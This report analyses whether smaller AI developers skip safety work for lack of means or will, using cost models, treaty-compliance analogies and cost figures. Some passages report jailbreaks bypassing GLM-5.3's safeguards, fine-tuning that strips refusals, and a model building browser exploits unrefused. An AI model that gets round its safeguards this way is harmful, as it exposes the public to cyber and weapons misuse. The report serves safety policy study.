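# Why Smaller AI Developers Do Less Safety Work: Inability or Unwillingness

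## Smaller developers and the safety work in question

Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put some effort into keeping those models from causing harm. They train a model to refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks, test what harm people could do with it, and monitor customers for misuse. Laboratories with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually do more of this work than developers with less capable ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a survey for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no common standard for deciding when a model is fit for open release.

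One remedy is to make safety work cheaper. A government or a foundation could pay for it, or a leading laboratory could publish its methods and tools for anyone to copy. Whether that would help depends on whether the developers who now skip safety methods would use them if they were free. Developers that lack only the money, staff or access would, but one that prefers its model without safeguards, perhaps because users like a model that refuses less, would not. A developer might also ignore the free methods if it thinks safeguards are futile because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

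Whether smaller developers do less safety work because they are unable or unwilling probably varies by developer, and for a single developer it may vary by the kind of safety work. Understanding why requires some background on how their models are made.

### Training a chat model and releasing its weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text the program produces in response to other text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of writing and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but does not behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer.

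Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. This stage also includes refusal training, in which the developer gives the model harmful requests and trains it to decline them. A base model trained on chemistry textbooks has not learned to refuse, and will continue a text about explosives much as it would continue a recipe.

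A developer can redo post-training without repeating pretraining, the more expensive stage before it. Z.ai, a Beijing company, wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, released in August 2026, that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. One of those gains was in finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that grew faster than the company had expected. A developer that never pretrains a model can therefore still change a lot about what a model does, including what it refuses.

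That requires access to the weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. "Open source" normally implies that the training data and code are available as well. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

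Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware, where the original developer cannot see how it is used. They can also fine-tune the model by training it on new data, then pass the altered copy on. The developer cannot recall any of these copies. Users can remove a model's refusals on purpose or lose them by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

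### Three groups of developers

Debate about "smaller developers" tends to run together organisations that have little in common except that they trail the leaders.

Some smaller developers, such as Mistral in Paris, DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Z.ai, are well-funded companies that train their own large models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and had doubled its revenue every year since 2022. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July its market value was about $65 billion. It cannot spend that market value, however, and none of these companies has an easy business. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes the finances of open-weight startups such as DeepSeek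 and Moonshot AI as even harder than those of the closed laboratories. It also reports that the Chinese state supports both companies, along with Z.ai and Alibaba, through channels that include a fund of about $8 billion. Lack of money is therefore not the obvious explanation for any safety work that such well-funded companies leave undone.

Startups and research institutes with small budgets may have to choose between hiring someone to test for dangerous capabilities and hiring someone they need to get the model trained at all, so inability is a much more natural first guess in their case. Examples include the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle that trains the Olmo models, and a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

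Another group is the individuals and loose collectives who modify other people's models, often at home. By number of models, they are probably the largest group by far. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts 2.5 million public ones, according to Tech.eu. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks the roughly 1,500 main language models on which most other work builds. The comparison is loose, because the 2.5 million include image generators, classifiers and repackaged copies, but very many models do build on a relatively small number. The report also found that Alibaba's Qwen models alone were the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026, so a large share of these modifiers start with whatever refusal training Alibaba gives Qwen.

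Expense doesn't fit well as an explanation for developers who modify existing models, because the models they download already come with refusal training for free. If a fine-tuned model refuses less than the original, either the developer deliberately removed the refusals or the new training weakened them. Less expensive refusal training would not prevent deliberate removal, but it might help with accidental weakening if it gave developers a simple way to check a fine-tuned model and restore what it had lost.

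### The work itself

"Safety work" covers at least five activities, which differ in how often a developer has to do them and whether they change the model.

| Safety work | What the developer does | Once or continuously | In the model or around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material from the training text | Once per base model | In the model |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Once per version, with repairs in later versions | In the model |
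| Dangerous-capability tests | Measures how much the model could help with, say, a cyberattack | Once per version, ideally before release | Around it |
| Monitoring of a hosted service | Screens requests and answers, bans abusive users | Continuously, while the service runs | Around it |
| Published risk policy | States which risks it tests for and how it will respond | Once, with revisions, though keeping to it never stops | Around it |

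Data filtering is mostly limited to developers that do their own pretraining, since a model like Qwen has already been trained on its pretraining data by the time someone else fine-tunes it. Anyone who can post-train a model can do refusal training, but it needs upkeep because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The developer of a closed model can quickly fix it for all users, while the developer of an open-weight model can only include the fix in the next release, which users may not switch to.

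Developers use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether they have a reason to delay a release, restrict it or add safeguards. A free test therefore improves safety only to the extent that the developer is ready to act on a bad result.

Of these kinds of safety work, monitoring depends most on how the developer distributes its model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that monitoring, user bans and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) all require control over access to the model. A company that publishes its weights can monitor its own hosted service, but not the copies other people run. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tune has no service to monitor.

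A risk policy is the cheapest item to produce but possibly the most expensive to honour, since a serious one commits the developer to tests and delays. When Özcan and colleagues looked in mid-2025, Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but nothing on capability testing. Meta, a far richer company, had published a safety framework and then released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against it. Outside groups have since graded companies on such conduct, and differences in money clearly don't fully explain the differences in grades.

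### One company, item by item

Safety work can be uneven within a single developer, as Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 shows. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and had no malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison but less often than the other Chinese models. Z.ai had reported no results for safeguards.

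CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's hosted version might behave differently, while the American models ran with their developers' classifiers switched on. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from those classifiers, which nobody can attach to a downloaded model.

The company did more with GLM-5.3. It announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and it released them after an evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The resulting safeguards were weak, at least by a competitor's account. In Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed them between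 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. CAISI had found the earlier GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. Either the newer model is easier to jailbreak or Anthropic chose better attacks, and the two sets of tests do not show which.

No single explanation easily fits all of this. Z.ai evidently had the means to delay release and pay for outside testing. It may have deliberately let its models build exploits, because defenders need them too. When hackers attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company first tried closed frontier models, but their guardrails blocked its requests and it turned to a GLM model, as @IT recounts. Z.ai could not have monitored downloaded copies, however much it spent. Publishing the missing safeguard results for GLM-5.2 would have cost almost nothing if Z.ai had them, but an outsider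 cannot tell whether it did. A grant for safety work would have met a different obstacle in each case.

### How far behind the followers are

This matters because followers' models are months rather than years out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

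A newer estimate is slightly shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

For hacking skills the lag seems to be longer, and the estimates agree less well. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower estimate comes from 70 short tasks and the upper one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In October, Barry's data note for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,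 put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so this need not mean that the gap has widened again.

The followers may be somewhat further behind than such numbers suggest. Closed laboratories may reach a given score well before they release anything. Developers also tend to look better on public tests than on unpublished ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI, using an unpublished software benchmark, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

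The estimates also describe the best open-weight models, whose developers are not all small. Amazon is a large company, and OpenAI has also published open weights. The estimated lag applies mostly to well-funded companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, and institutes with small budgets are presumably further behind. Those who modify existing models, however, can start work on the day the weights are released, so an altered copy of a leading open model can appear soon after the original.

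Hardware holds the modifiers back. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The hardware limit delays the modifiers, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

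## What counts as inability and what counts as unwillingness

When a developer publishes no results from dangerous-capability tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it lacked the money to run them or did not want to. The developer's own explanation is weak evidence, because saying it could not afford the tests makes it look better than admitting it did not want to run them. A more useful question is whether the developer would run the tests if they cost less.

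A developer is unable to do a piece of safety work if it is willing to do it at the present price but lacks the money, staff or access. It is unwilling if it would not do the work even if it took no money or staff time. Many developers are probably between the two, or price-sensitive. They could pay for the work but don't think it is worth the present price, and would do it at a lower one.

The labels "inability" and "unwillingness" apply to each safety measure separately. A startup that builds on Qwen cannot filter Qwen's pretraining data, but it may be unwilling to test its own version even though it could.

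### A decision rule

Four quantities, all in dollars, turn these definitions into a rule:

- b is the private benefit, meaning what the developer itself gains from the measure.
- m is the cost in money and staff time.
- r is what the developer loses in revenue, users or its place in public rankings of models.
- w is the money it can spend on the measure.

The developer adopts the measure if b ≥ m + r and m ≤ w. The measure's benefit to the developer must at least equal its full cost, m + r, and the developer must be able to pay the billed part, m.

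The benefit b might include fewer scandals, lower legal risk, sales to corporate customers who insist on safeguards, and whatever the founders would pay for a clear conscience. Preventing harm to strangers adds to b only if the developer cares about that harm or somebody makes the developer pay for it. A measure worth millions of dollars to the public can therefore be worth only a few thousand to the developer, who can be unwilling to adopt it without malice.

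The following four developers are invented, and the amounts are in thousands of dollars. Each is considering the same measure, which costs 300.

| Developer | b | m | r | w | At full price | With a subsidy of 200 | Free of charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 50 | 100 | Cannot pay | Adopts | Adopts |
| B | 200 | 300 | 50 | 1,000 | Declines | Adopts | Adopts |
| C | 100 | 300 | 400 | 5,000 | Declines | Declines | Declines |
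| D | 10 | 300 | 20 | 1,000 | Declines | Declines | Declines |

A wants the measure because it would gain 500 at a total cost of 350, but it has only 100 to spend. A subsidy of 200 lowers m to 100, which A can just pay. B has plenty of money but would give up 350 to gain 200. With the subsidy it gives up only 150, so it adopts. C would lose 400 in users and revenue for a benefit of 100, so it declines even when the work is free. For C to adopt, someone would have to do the work for it and also pay it 300.

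D declines because it expects others to remove the safeguard, which leaves it a benefit of only 10. The definition counts D as unwilling, though the word describes its attitude badly. If nobody could remove the safeguard and b were then 400, D would adopt it without a subsidy.

A and B both respond to the subsidy in the table, but they would respond differently to unconditional cash. If a foundation gave each of them 200, A's budget would rise to 300 and it could buy the measure. B's budget would rise to 1,200, but its reasons for declining would stay the same, so it would keep the money. To change B's decision, the help has to be tied to the measure, as with a free tool or a grant that pays only for testing.

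A would come out 150 ahead if it borrowed the money, but it may be unable to, partly because it can't repay a bank with a better reputation or a clear conscience. A lender might well advance the 200 if A had a signed contract from a customer who required the measure. This kind of inability should therefore be most common where safety work benefits the developer but doesn't bring in cash.

### Ignorance, deadlines and objections of principle

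The rule assumes that developers know what they are choosing between. In *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure*, an OECD report on why people and businesses break regulations, Parker (2000) treats knowledge as a condition separate from willingness and ability. One example is a Norwegian regulation that from 1992 required all employers to set up a control system for environmental, health and safety matters. In a 1994 evaluation covering 100 top managers, 43% of those at small and medium-sized companies had never heard of it, against 6% at large ones. The sample was small, but the gap is wide, and a subsidy for compliance would have been wasted on managers who did not know the regulation existed.

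Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and accidentally weakens its refusals may also be unaware of the problem. Telling them about it, without changing what a fix would cost, would test this. If they then fix the model, the cause was a lack of knowledge rather than inability or unwillingness.

However, ignorance can come from a lack of staff. Parker cites research on workplace safety in England and Wales, where companies with safety personnel had little trouble using the official guidance, while managers of small companies without such staff usually lacked the time to read it. Similarly, a two-person startup may not know about a free testing tool because neither person has had time to look for one.

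Parker also lists high cost as a reason for unwillingness. This is right for B, which declines after weighing the cost against the benefit, but not for A, which has already decided that the measure is worth the money.

A deadline can also keep a measure from getting done, even when it satisfies both halves of the rule, because the engineers who would carry it out have more urgent work. A developer in this position needs only time, and it should do the work once the model is released. If it finds a new deadline after every launch, it will look just like an unwilling developer, and after several releases there is little point in distinguishing the two.

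Some developers object to refusals on principle, perhaps because they see them as censorship or as an obstacle to legitimate work, such as Hugging Face's response to the attack on it. C has no such objection but fears losing users. If a law imposed the measure on all of C's competitors, users could not avoid it by switching, and r might fall to zero. A subsidy of 200 would then be just enough, since C would pay 100 for a benefit of 100. A developer with a principled objection would still decline, because for it b is negative. That developer might still be willing to publish capability tests, which do not stop anyone from using the model.

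### Two hard cases

If a startup could run a safety test only by delaying its launch, its founders will probably say that they can't run it. Whether they are right depends on what causes the delay.

Suppose, again with invented figures in thousands of dollars, that the test would bring the startup a benefit of 150 and that it has 100 to spend. If its own staff run the test, the cost is 40, but the launch slips by two months and a rival takes 200 in sales. The startup declines, and it would decline even if the test were free, because the lost sales alone exceed the benefit. Now suppose it could hire contractors to run the test for 120 with no delay. It would do so, but it is 20 short. Here the startup is unable to run the test, and a grant of 20 would solve the problem.

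So the question is whether money could remove the delay, which it often could. If it could not, for example because an outside evaluator needs two months regardless of the fee, the startup counts as unwilling, however sympathetic its reasons. The exception is a startup that would run out of cash before the later launch date. The extra months of wages are then part of m, and they exceed w. If the founders would otherwise have accepted the delay, they are unable.

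A firm that says it cannot afford safety work while raising a large funding round looks easier to judge. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002), a study of how European Union member states carry out EU laws, classifies similar excuses. Governments often said they were "unable" to comply when an interest group was pressing them not to. Tallberg counted such cases as a matter of preference if the government kept the final decision, and as incapacity only if the central government could not secure compliance by itself, for instance because a region held the legislative power.

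By that standard, a firm that spends all its new money on chips has chosen not to fund testing. Its safety team may truthfully say it has no budget, but management made that decision. The sum w should therefore be what the firm could spend, which may be much more than it has set aside.

This still doesn't make the firm unwilling in the strict sense. Like B, it might adopt the measure if it cost less. Investors may also have restricted how the money can be spent, in which case they have the final say and it is their preferences that count, not the managers'. Offering to fund only the safety work would be a better test than examining the firm's accounts. If the firm turns that down too, and can't give a reason such as lost time, a lack of money was not what stopped it.

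### The same dispute about treaties

In the 1990s, scholars of international relations had a similar argument about why states break treaties. Each side had evidence, and each recommended a different remedy.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally mean to keep their agreements and rarely break them on purpose. They give three other causes of violations: vague treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They treat these causes as defences, like those offered in court, that work only for a state that has acted in good faith.

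How much a state's capacity matters depends on what the treaty demands. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions is harder to keep, because the government has to pass laws, write detailed regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers.

Their clearest example of incapacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their yearly consumption of the chemicals it restricts. A group of experts found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, and that most of these could not report without technical help. The protocol was also the first treaty whose members promised developing countries substantial funding for the extra costs of complying, which is close to a subsidy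 for safety work.

The general claim that states tend to comply has less support than the example. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can show it statistically. They adopt it as a working assumption because it helps them look for ways to improve compliance.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but doubt that this means much, because states mostly choose to make treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The article compares these states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

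Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger penalties. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can hold both to a cut of 5%. With permanent retaliation, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries value the future, but they show how quickly mild penalties become too weak as the cuts deepen.

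Their real cases support the same conclusion. Rich states were often the main violators of international fishing agreements. Monitoring catches is expensive, but those states could have paid for it if they had thought it was in their interest. They also saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other states were likely to ignore the rules, which is roughly D's reasoning. Oil tankers routinely broke limits on discharging oil at sea, but they complied almost perfectly with a later rule requiring separate ballast tanks, even though the tanks were costly. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Tanks are also much easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean, so the penalty does not fully explain the better compliance.

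Downs and colleagues even dispute the lesson of the Montreal Protocol. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the treaty, and one analysis they cite concluded that polluters had been prepared to make them voluntarily. If so, financial help may have worked partly because it paid for something states did not much mind doing. They concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement.

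The two sides also classify low priority differently. In a later book that Tallberg quotes, Chayes and Chayes list a lack of "priority" beside a lack of capability, as an alternative to wilful disobedience. In Tallberg's account of the opposing school, a state that uses its scarce resources for other things has decided not to comply. Both descriptions fit the same facts, which is a good reason to give low priority its own category.

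Tallberg found both inability and unwillingness to comply in the European Union. The Union based its air pollution rules on German practice, so Germany had nothing to change, while Spain refused to carry them out because of the cost of upgrading its system. Finland, by contrast, was held back by delays in the semi-autonomous Åland Islands, which had some of the legislative power. These delays led to many legal proceedings against Finland, but the number fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999 once the country found an arrangement to deal with the problem. Tallberg concludes that help and penalties work best together, though the Union has a permanent prosecutor and a court to apply them, and most treaties have neither.

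The distinction between refraining and acting is probably the most useful idea to carry over to AI developers. A developer needs money and skill to filter a training set, but needs neither to leave a downloaded model's refusals in place. The warning about shallow treaties also applies. If a company promises only the tests it already runs, it will have a perfect record, but that record doesn't show what the company would do if keeping a promise required a sacrifice.

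The presumption of good faith applies less well to AI developers. Chayes and Chayes infer it largely from the effort states put into negotiating treaties, which would make little sense if they did not expect to be bound by them. Many smaller developers have never promised anyone to do safety work, so their good faith cannot be inferred in this way. The model of retaliation also applies poorly. A country can respond to a broken tariff agreement by raising its own tariffs, but a laboratory that dropped its own safeguards in response to a rival's carelessness would mainly hurt the public.

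### Five tests

Nobody outside a developer can observe b, m, r and w directly, but outsiders can often observe five things that the explanations predict differently.

One test is whether safety work rises with wealth. If A's budget grows from 100 to 300, it adopts the measure, while extra money changes nothing for B, C or D. It is better to follow a single developer before and after it raises money than to compare rich and poor developers, because a rich company usually also has more reputation to lose and more corporate customers to reassure, so its b is higher too. A failure by a rich organisation does not prove that it did not care. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

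Outsiders can also check whether a developer takes measures that require very little money or effort, such as publishing the results of tests it has already run. A and B would take these measures, but C and D would not. Refusing one is stronger evidence than accepting one, since a developer may accept such a measure precisely because it changes nothing. Outsiders can also easily underestimate the effort a measure requires. Many members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, lacked the expertise to collect the data for even a yearly figure on chemical consumption.

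A third test is whether a developer pays to remove safety measures. Suppose the four developers each download a model that already contains the measure, so it costs them nothing. Removing it would gain them r but lose them b. A would be worse off by 450 and B by 150. C would gain 300, so it would remove the measure if doing so cost less than that. D would gain only 10, so it would have little reason to remove it. Of the five tests, this one best separates C from D, and a lack of money can't easily explain why a developer would pay to remove safety. The removal must be deliberate, however, because fine-tuning can also remove safety by accident.

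Which content a developer restricts is also informative. A company that reliably blocks political topics or copyrighted lyrics but answers questions about weapons has the staff and tools to train refusals, so a general lack of means cannot be the reason. Parker describes something similar among very small businesses in Mexico. Regulation cost them the equivalent of 17% of their revenue, and very few registered with the tax or social security authorities, but most paid their workers the Christmas bonus that both law and custom required. They found money for the obligation that people around them took seriously. However, some content is harder to restrict. Deciding which neutrally worded requests to refuse, such as the exploit-building tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused, takes more skill than spotting a stated bad intention.

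Finally, a developer's response to demands from regulators or buyers can help distinguish inability from unwillingness. If a regulator threatens C with a fine of 600, the measure becomes worth 700 to C, which equals its full cost, and C adopts it without any help. A does not adopt it under the same threat, because it still has only 100 to spend and must pay the fine or leave the market. A developer that complies within weeks, with no new money, could have complied before. A buyer's demand is less conclusive, because a large contract also brings in cash, so A would adopt the measure too.

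How developers respond will also depend on who is checking. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat et al., 2024) reviewed 35 articles on how regulators influence organisations and found mixed results for sanctions but better ones for inspections. A quick change may not last. Parker reports that tax compliance in Argentina surged after authorities increased enforcement around 1992, then fell again as businesses found more complex ways to evade. A developer that adds refusals the week a rule takes effect should therefore be given the same test again a year later.

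## Whether smaller developers can afford safety work

The usual argument that smaller developers are unable to do more safety work starts with fixed costs. Much safety work costs the same whether a developer has a thousand users or a hundred million, and a small firm has less revenue to pay for it. Small firms also lack specialists, such as biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer, and some of the weapons information they would need is classified.

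All of this is true of some safety work. But one kind can cost 200,000 times as much as another, so a developer that can't afford the most expensive kind may easily afford the cheapest.

### What each kind of work costs

Basic refusal training costs almost nothing. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 examples to train five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight A5000 GPUs, which would cost $9 at the rate of $1.50 per GPU-hour that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses for a similar chip. That model's average share of safe answers on four benchmarks rose from 55.7% to 94.6%, and its average score on five reasoning tests fell by about one point.

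Producing the examples took more effort than training on them. Wang and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They had one model write a reasoned answer to each request under a written safety policy, had another model grade the answers, and kept 1,000 examples. A developer that uses the finished set doesn't have to repeat this work.

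Other methods need similarly few resources. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports 90 minutes on one processor for a model of the same size, and *Safety Tax* (2025) reports ten minutes on eight much faster processors for a model four times as large. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 examples, but the model must already be able to refuse, so the method suits someone fine-tuning a finished chat model better than a developer starting from its own base model.

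The leading open-weight models are far larger than these models, but even a thousand times the computing that Wang and colleagues needed would cost only $9,000. Engineers' time and later fixes for new jailbreaks would probably cost more. Still, a company that can afford to pretrain a model can afford a basic version of refusal training.

Publicly available safety benchmarks are also cheap to run. *Risky-Bench* (2026) puts AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, through about 1,000 test runs each and estimates the cost at $50 to $500 per model. The prices and quantities of text it lists imply a higher cost of about $1,050 for the most expensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but that is still a small amount.

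More demanding tests cost much more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut one question-and-answer benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. They can cut agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task takes many steps and the results vary from run to run. Running nine models through nine agent benchmarks once cost about $40,000, and doing every run eight times would cost about $320,000. Most of these benchmarks measure useful skills rather than dangerous ones, but testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also requires long tasks, so it probably costs a similar amount.

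A risk policy costs staff time, perhaps a few weeks of it if the developer adapts one that a larger company has published.

Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them, are among the more expensive kinds of safety work. An account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a trial that its author ran with the research group Active Site in 2025. The team recruited 153 novices to spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks, such as those involved in reconstructing a virus, and gave some of them language models and the others only the internet. The models had no significant effect on whether people completed the three core tasks. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

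Developers rarely publish what they pay for expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on the resources that frequent red-teaming requires. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year.

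Round-the-clock monitoring has no standard price, but a rough estimate is possible. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 full-time employees. *Startups and AI policy*, an explainer by Jung and Lindfors for the startup lobby group Engine, gives base salaries of up to $150,000 for AI developers. At that salary, one post would cost $630,000 a year. Lower-paid staff could do much of the work, and software can do most of the screening, but someone has to build that software. METR estimates that the classifiers some companies now use to catch questions about chemical and biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

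Jung and Lindfors also estimate that the average seed-stage startup, one that has raised only its first round of money, has a budget of about $655,000 a year. The table compares the prices with that budget and with the $105 million that Z.ai earned in 2025.

| Safety work | Price | Share of startup's yearly budget | Share of Z.ai's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, 8-billion-parameter model | $9 in computing | 0.001% | Almost nothing |
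| Agent safety benchmark | $50 to $500 per model | 0.01% to 0.08% | Almost nothing |
| Risk policy | Staff time | Depends on salaries | Depends on salaries |
| Monitoring, one post at all hours | $630,000 a year | 96% | 0.6% |
| Expert red-teaming | Rarely public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Uplift trial with novices | $1.9 million | 290% | 1.8% |

### Who could pay

An uplift trial would take the startup's whole budget for almost three years, so the startup is unable to run one, however much it wants to. Z.ai could run one for 1.8% of its revenue. That is a real expense for a company that may not be making a profit, but Z.ai could choose to pay it. If Z.ai declines, it is at most price-sensitive rather than unable to pay.

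A small firm may also face higher testing costs relative to its other costs. Developers test many intermediate versions of a model, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that for small models this testing can cost more than the training. A laboratory that can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be unable to afford to run the benchmarks that other researchers take seriously.

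However, a developer doesn't have to pay for a whole uplift trial. Most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. METR suggests that companies could pool their money or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. A smaller developer can also use trials of the leading models. Its own model performs roughly as those models did some months earlier, so their results give some idea of what it could do. The comparison is only approximate, since a closed model may refuse questions that the smaller developer's model would answer.

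Computing also costs less for developers that are behind. Cottier reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so a developer that reaches the score later can probably run the same test for much less than the leader paid.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. METR notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the virus trial was running. METR suggests running trials on a schedule independent of releases, perhaps twice a year, and having companies tighten their safeguards later if the results are bad. Developers can't do this with open weights once they are released, so they would have to wait for the result before releasing them, and a grant would not shorten the eight-week wait.

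### Specialists

According to METR's account, the main barrier to more uplift trials is a shortage of talented people, especially people who can organise a trial, rather than cost. The author's own trial was funded, which may make that view easier to hold. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of AI safety and ethics researchers, describes one who had a fully developed proposal for a study of how people interact with AI but lost a major grant and could not find the estimated $300,000. This researcher was not a developer, but the case is a clear example of inability. Others in the study had supervisors who opposed research on human subjects, or worked at institutions that did not value it, and more money might not have changed that.

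The shortage of specialists restricts testing more than training. A developer needs a virologist to find out whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, but not to train the model to decline the request. Experts become important for training when a developer wants the model to help legitimate biologists and refuse everyone else, because the developer then has to decide which requests go beyond ordinary research.

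Governments can supply some of the missing expertise, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which is an advantage over closed models. But a test done after release comes too late for the developer to withhold the weights.

### What startups reported

If lack of money were the main obstacle, startups with more funding should do more safety work. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed 225 AI startups in early 2021, before the present wave of chatbots. The average firm was about four years old and had 36 employees, though almost half had fewer than eleven. The questions were about ethics, mainly bias and privacy, so the survey is only indirect evidence about refusal training or tests for dangerous capabilities.

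Bessen and colleagues found that 58% of the startups they surveyed had written AI principles. Principles are easy to write, so the researchers also asked whether firms had given anything up to follow them. Because of their principles, 23% of firms had turned down business, 21% had dropped training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these things.

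Funding was a weak predictor of whether firms had principles. Firms that had raised money before 2020 were no more likely than others to have them, and firms with institutional investors were about 25 percentage points less likely. The only positive link was among firms that met both conditions. The working paper's abstract nevertheless lists later-stage funding among the factors that make principles more likely. The abstract of the version published that July, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, leaves funding out.

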